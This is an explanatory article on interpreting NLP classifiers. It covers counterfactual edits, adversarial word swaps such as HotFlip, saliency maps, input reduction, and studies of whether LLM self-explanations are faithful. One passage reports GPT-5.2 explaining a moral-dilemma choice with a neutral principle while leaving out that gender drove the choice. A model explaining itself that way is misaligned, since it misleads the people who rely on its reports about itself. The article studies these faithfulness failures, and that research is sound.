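AllenNLP's maintainers stopped adding features and promised to fix bugs only until 16 December 2022. They asked for someone to take over its Interpret component because they knew of no alternative to it.

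### What "almost" leaves open

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different prediction. For a target label $t$, it solves

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = t$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, such as the number of changed words. Some definitions don't name a target. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, require only that the prediction change, while Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, require a specific alternative. Both studies use two-label tasks, where the two conditions are the same.

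A successful targeted attack changes the model's output to the target, so that $f(x') = t$, but it may not find the smallest change that does this. The search is approximate, so a failure may only mean that the gradient estimates ranked the wrong words highest or that a suitable word wasn't available. For models that build their embeddings from characters, AllenNLP's version of the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues considers at most 5,000 replacement words by default.

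A successful edit can also include unnecessary swaps, such as A when a search changes the prediction to Sports using all three swaps. As in label-only attacks, the researcher can restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the model still predicts Sports. The remaining edit has no unnecessary swaps, although a different edit might be smaller.

Several edits may be equally small. If replacing "contest" with "final" changed the headline's label to Sports, just as "match" does, and a search returned only one of the two swaps, the choice between them would be arbitrary. It is safer to present a set of swaps as one way to reach the target.

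A word swap may produce unnatural text, such as a recommendation "to inadequate". The model probably saw few such sentences in training, so its response may not show how it treats ordinary reviews. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes a related problem with explanations based on altered inputs. Someone can build a model that behaves well on altered inputs and badly on real ones.

Finally, the result describes the model, not the world. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and outputs the explanation that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. Even if that explanation is true of the model, lowering the man's blood pressure might not reduce his risk that much, because the model may have learned a correlation that isn't causal.

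### Why a successful swap doesn't identify the main reason

An untargeted swap that succeeds supports a narrow claim: the prediction depends on this word, given this replacement and the rest of the text. It doesn't show that the word was the main reason for the prediction. In the simple word-count classifier assumed for the running example, each word has a fixed weight $w$ for each label, so a swap changes the World logit by

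$$\Delta z_{\text{World}} = w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}$$

Swap A lowers this logit by 1.0. This could be because "Leaders" has a weight of 1.0 and "Executives" a weight of zero, or because "Leaders" has a weight of zero and "Executives" a weight of -1.0. In the second case, the original word did not contribute to the World prediction. The change from "anyone" to "inadequate" is probably closer to this case.

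Trying several replacements helps to tell these cases apart, and may show that only some of them change the label. Replacing "contest" with "match" leaves the headline labeled World, while replacing it with "bidding" changes the label to Business, given the effects assumed for "bidding" earlier.

Single swaps can also fail to show that a word is important. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive label, swapping only one leaves the label positive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* makes a similar point about greedy searches, which can miss combined effects such as a double negative.

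### Saliency maps, input reduction and counterfactual edits

Other methods also try to explain individual predictions, but their results support different claims:

| Method | What it does | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Scores each word, often by the length of its gradient | A small change to this word's embedding could change the loss quickly |
| Input reduction | Deletes words while the prediction stays the same | The remaining words are enough for this prediction |
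| Untargeted swap | Replaces words until the prediction changes | The prediction depends on these words, given these replacements |
| Targeted swap | Replaces words until the model predicts a chosen label | These replacements are enough to produce that label |
| Counterfactual edit | Changes the text as little as possible to get a named prediction | A change of this size is enough to produce that label |

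Wallace and colleagues' toolkit includes three kinds of saliency map. The simplest uses the gradient at the original text. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the text, and SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly noisy copies. All three reduce each word's gradient to its length, which discards the sign. The map therefore doesn't show whether a highlighted word counts for or against the prediction, but swapping the word can.

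Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, describe an interface that combines saliency maps with manual edits and automatic attacks, including HotFlip. In one case study, a BERT sentiment classifier correctly labelled all 56 sentences containing "not" in a set of film reviews. For example, it labelled "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" negative, and the saliency maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" instead made it mildly positive. These edits showed that the model was combining the highlighted words much as a reader would, which the saliency maps alone could not show.

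Input reduction repeatedly deletes the word with the smallest gradient, stopping before the prediction changes. Wallace and colleagues applied it to a model that tags names in a sentence and found that "in downtown" was enough for the Location tag. The model might have chosen that tag without the phrase, because other words could have been enough. The reduced texts are usually nonsense, but the model often stays confident, which is why the toolkit classes input reduction as an attack.

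Counterfactual edits are usually meant to be fluent. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) trains the language model T5 to fill gaps in a text given the text's label. MiCE then blanks out the words with the largest gradients and has T5 fill the gaps given the opposite label, repeating this until the model under test changes its prediction. Polyjuice uses GPT-2, trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. It generates edits without using the model under test, then keeps the ones that change that model's prediction most.

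For this reason, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* questions whether Polyjuice's edits faithfully explain the model. The edits show how the model responds to the changed text, but GPT-2 largely determines which edits are tried. In MiCE, T5 similarly proposes words that it associates with a label, but the model being tested may respond more strongly to other words.

### Edits that change the correct label

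A swap that changes the correct label fails as an attack but can still explain a prediction. For example, replacing "best" with "worst" in a rave review can show that the model responds to a word that should matter.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* separates adversarial examples from counterfactual ones by whether the correct label changes. This rule is useful for counting errors, but a strict version would be awkward for explanation, because how people labelled the new text would determine whether the same evidence about the model counted as a counterfactual explanation. In the gangster film review, "not the worst" arguably deserves a mildly positive label, so the edit fails as an attack, but it still shows that BERT handles the negation sensibly.

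Researchers can use swaps that change the correct label to check that a model uses relevant evidence, and swaps that leave it the same to look for evidence the model shouldn't be using. Both checks are useful because a model could pass the first by reacting to "worst" and fail the second by reacting to the name of a city.

### Why this label and not that one

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* cites social science work by Miller, who found that people often answer "why" questions by comparing what happened (the fact) with a "foil", something that could have happened but didn't. For the headline, World is the fact and Sports could be the foil.

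A researcher who runs a targeted attack chooses the foil. In an untargeted attack, the search settles on one, usually a label that is easy to reach. The choice affects which words appear to matter. World leads Business by 0.7 and Sports by 3.0, and the three swaps reduce those leads by different amounts:

| Swap | Fall in World's lead over Business | Fall in World's lead over Sports |
|---|---|---|
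| A: Leaders → Executives | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B: contest → match | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| C: capital → city | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The first word to look at when explaining why the model didn't choose a class depends on the class. It is "Leaders" for Business and "contest" for Sports.

The contrastive question is also slightly easier to answer than the targeted one, because Sports only has to overtake World. A and B together achieve this, even though they leave Sports tied with Business.

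### Edits that language models write to explain themselves

A large language model can explain its own prediction by writing a counterfactual edit, which is a change to the text that is supposed to change its answer, but it may still give the same answer to the edited text. A search avoids this by running the model on each edit before returning it. If a model could reliably write edits that change its answer, the search would be unnecessary.

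Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models from 2024. Each model classified a text, made minimal changes meant to reverse its prediction, and then classified the edited text. The texts were film reviews and sentence pairs, and each task had only two labels. The table shows how often the edit changed the prediction, averaged over three ways of prompting the model.

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
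|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LLaMA-3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen-2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | LLaMA-3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen-2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

The LLaMA-3 models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the Qwen-2.5 models range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion. In a regression on all the results, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points.

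Kalyvas and colleagues also measured the share of each model's edits that fell within passages people had marked as evidence for the correct label. For the largest models, it was between 50% and 59%. This share measures agreement with people, so a model that relies on words people ignore could score badly even if its edits accurately explain its predictions.

One prompt asked the model to list the words behind its prediction before editing them. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this made the edits look more human but less faithful. Their results support only part of this. For the three largest Qwen models, the edits changed the prediction less often with this prompt than with the basic prompt on both tasks. Averaged over all models and both tasks, though, they changed it slightly more often with this prompt (62.9% of the time, against 61.8%). The average was 65.4% when the model could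 see its earlier classification in the same conversation.

These figures don't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. To find out, Mayne and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of people and houses that each had two to four features. The income task, for example, had 1,920 combinations of age and education. The researchers ran each model on every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on predicting income, house prices and heart disease.

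When models weren't asked for a small change, most of their edits reversed the prediction but changed the input much more than necessary. On the house-price task, o3 proposed the largest possible house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the predicted price. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of edits were the smallest possible. Asking for the smallest change raised this share to 14.9%, but many more edits failed to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the share that reversed it fell from 97.1% to 36.3%.

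The models in Kalyvas and colleagues' study were also asked for minimal edits, yet the large ones usually succeeded. The tasks may explain the difference. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word of a review but moves it well past the border between negative and positive. On the income task, a model can change a person's age by one year and stop just short of the border. Mayne and colleagues also told the models exactly how they would measure distance, which may have encouraged very small changes.

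The two studies also seem to disagree about model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues observed came below that size.

### Whether explanations help anyone predict the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers often test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar inputs. In 2021, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reported that no such study of adversarial examples was known. It also reported that people shown Polyjuice's edits couldn't predict how the model would respond to them. This suggests that the edits revealed surprising behaviour, but not that seeing them would improve people's later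 predictions.

Recent tests have mostly used explanations written in ordinary sentences. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. Five other models then tried to predict each model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

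$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, so the models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack.

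This doesn't contradict the 2025 study, because a model may be able to describe roughly what matters to its answer without being able to predict exactly where that answer would change.

Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle that it shouldn't actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle applied equally to both versions, so the swap showed that the model's choice depended on gender, which its explanation had left out.

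People gain less from a model's explanations than these results suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy across 700 questions, 100 of each of seven types, rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. For questions that replaced a key term with a related word, accuracy rose from 76% to 80%.

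In the same study, weak language models acting as judges gained about 30 percentage points, and strong ones gained about 15. These gains are only loosely comparable with people's, because the judges covered more models and could apparently decline to guess. Part of their gain may come from declining less often. The judges' yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so a gain measured with language models is weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

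### Objections to swaps as explanations

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* objects that adversarial methods usually give the user no control over what the search looks for. A search might replace "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable" when changing "women's chess club" to "men's chess club" would reveal more. Choosing a target label doesn't solve this, because the search can still change any word. The user can instead restrict the replacements, for example to words for men and women.

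Mayne and colleagues (2026) criticise artificial edits in general. Random word insertions can produce texts unlike any real input, and changing one concept at a time can miss how concepts interact. They instead used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. A researcher using word swaps can partly answer the first criticism by allowing only replacements to which a language model assigns a high probability. Searches that combine several swaps partly answer the second, since they can find cases like B and C, where neither swap is enough by itself.

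*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a large language model can give different answers to the same input, so a different answer in a single run isn't firm evidence that the edit caused it. In the 2025 study, Mayne and colleagues checked whether this could explain their results. They reworded the income prompt 50 times and found that Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable except in a narrow region near the border between its two answers. Of the edits that originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions.

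That supports their conclusion about failed edits, but it is less reassuring for small edits that succeed. The smallest successful edit usually lies just past the model's decision boundary, where predictions are least stable. Researchers should run the original and edited texts through the model several times and compare how often each answer appears. A drop from nine "positive" answers in ten to one would be convincing, but a drop from six to four would not.

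Testing one chosen swap on many texts avoids relying on a single result near the model's decision boundary. Tenney and colleagues did this with a model that decides which person a pronoun refers to. In sentences about jobs where fewer than 25% of workers were women, the model was right 83% of the time when a male pronoun referred to the worker and 37.5% of the time when a female pronoun did.
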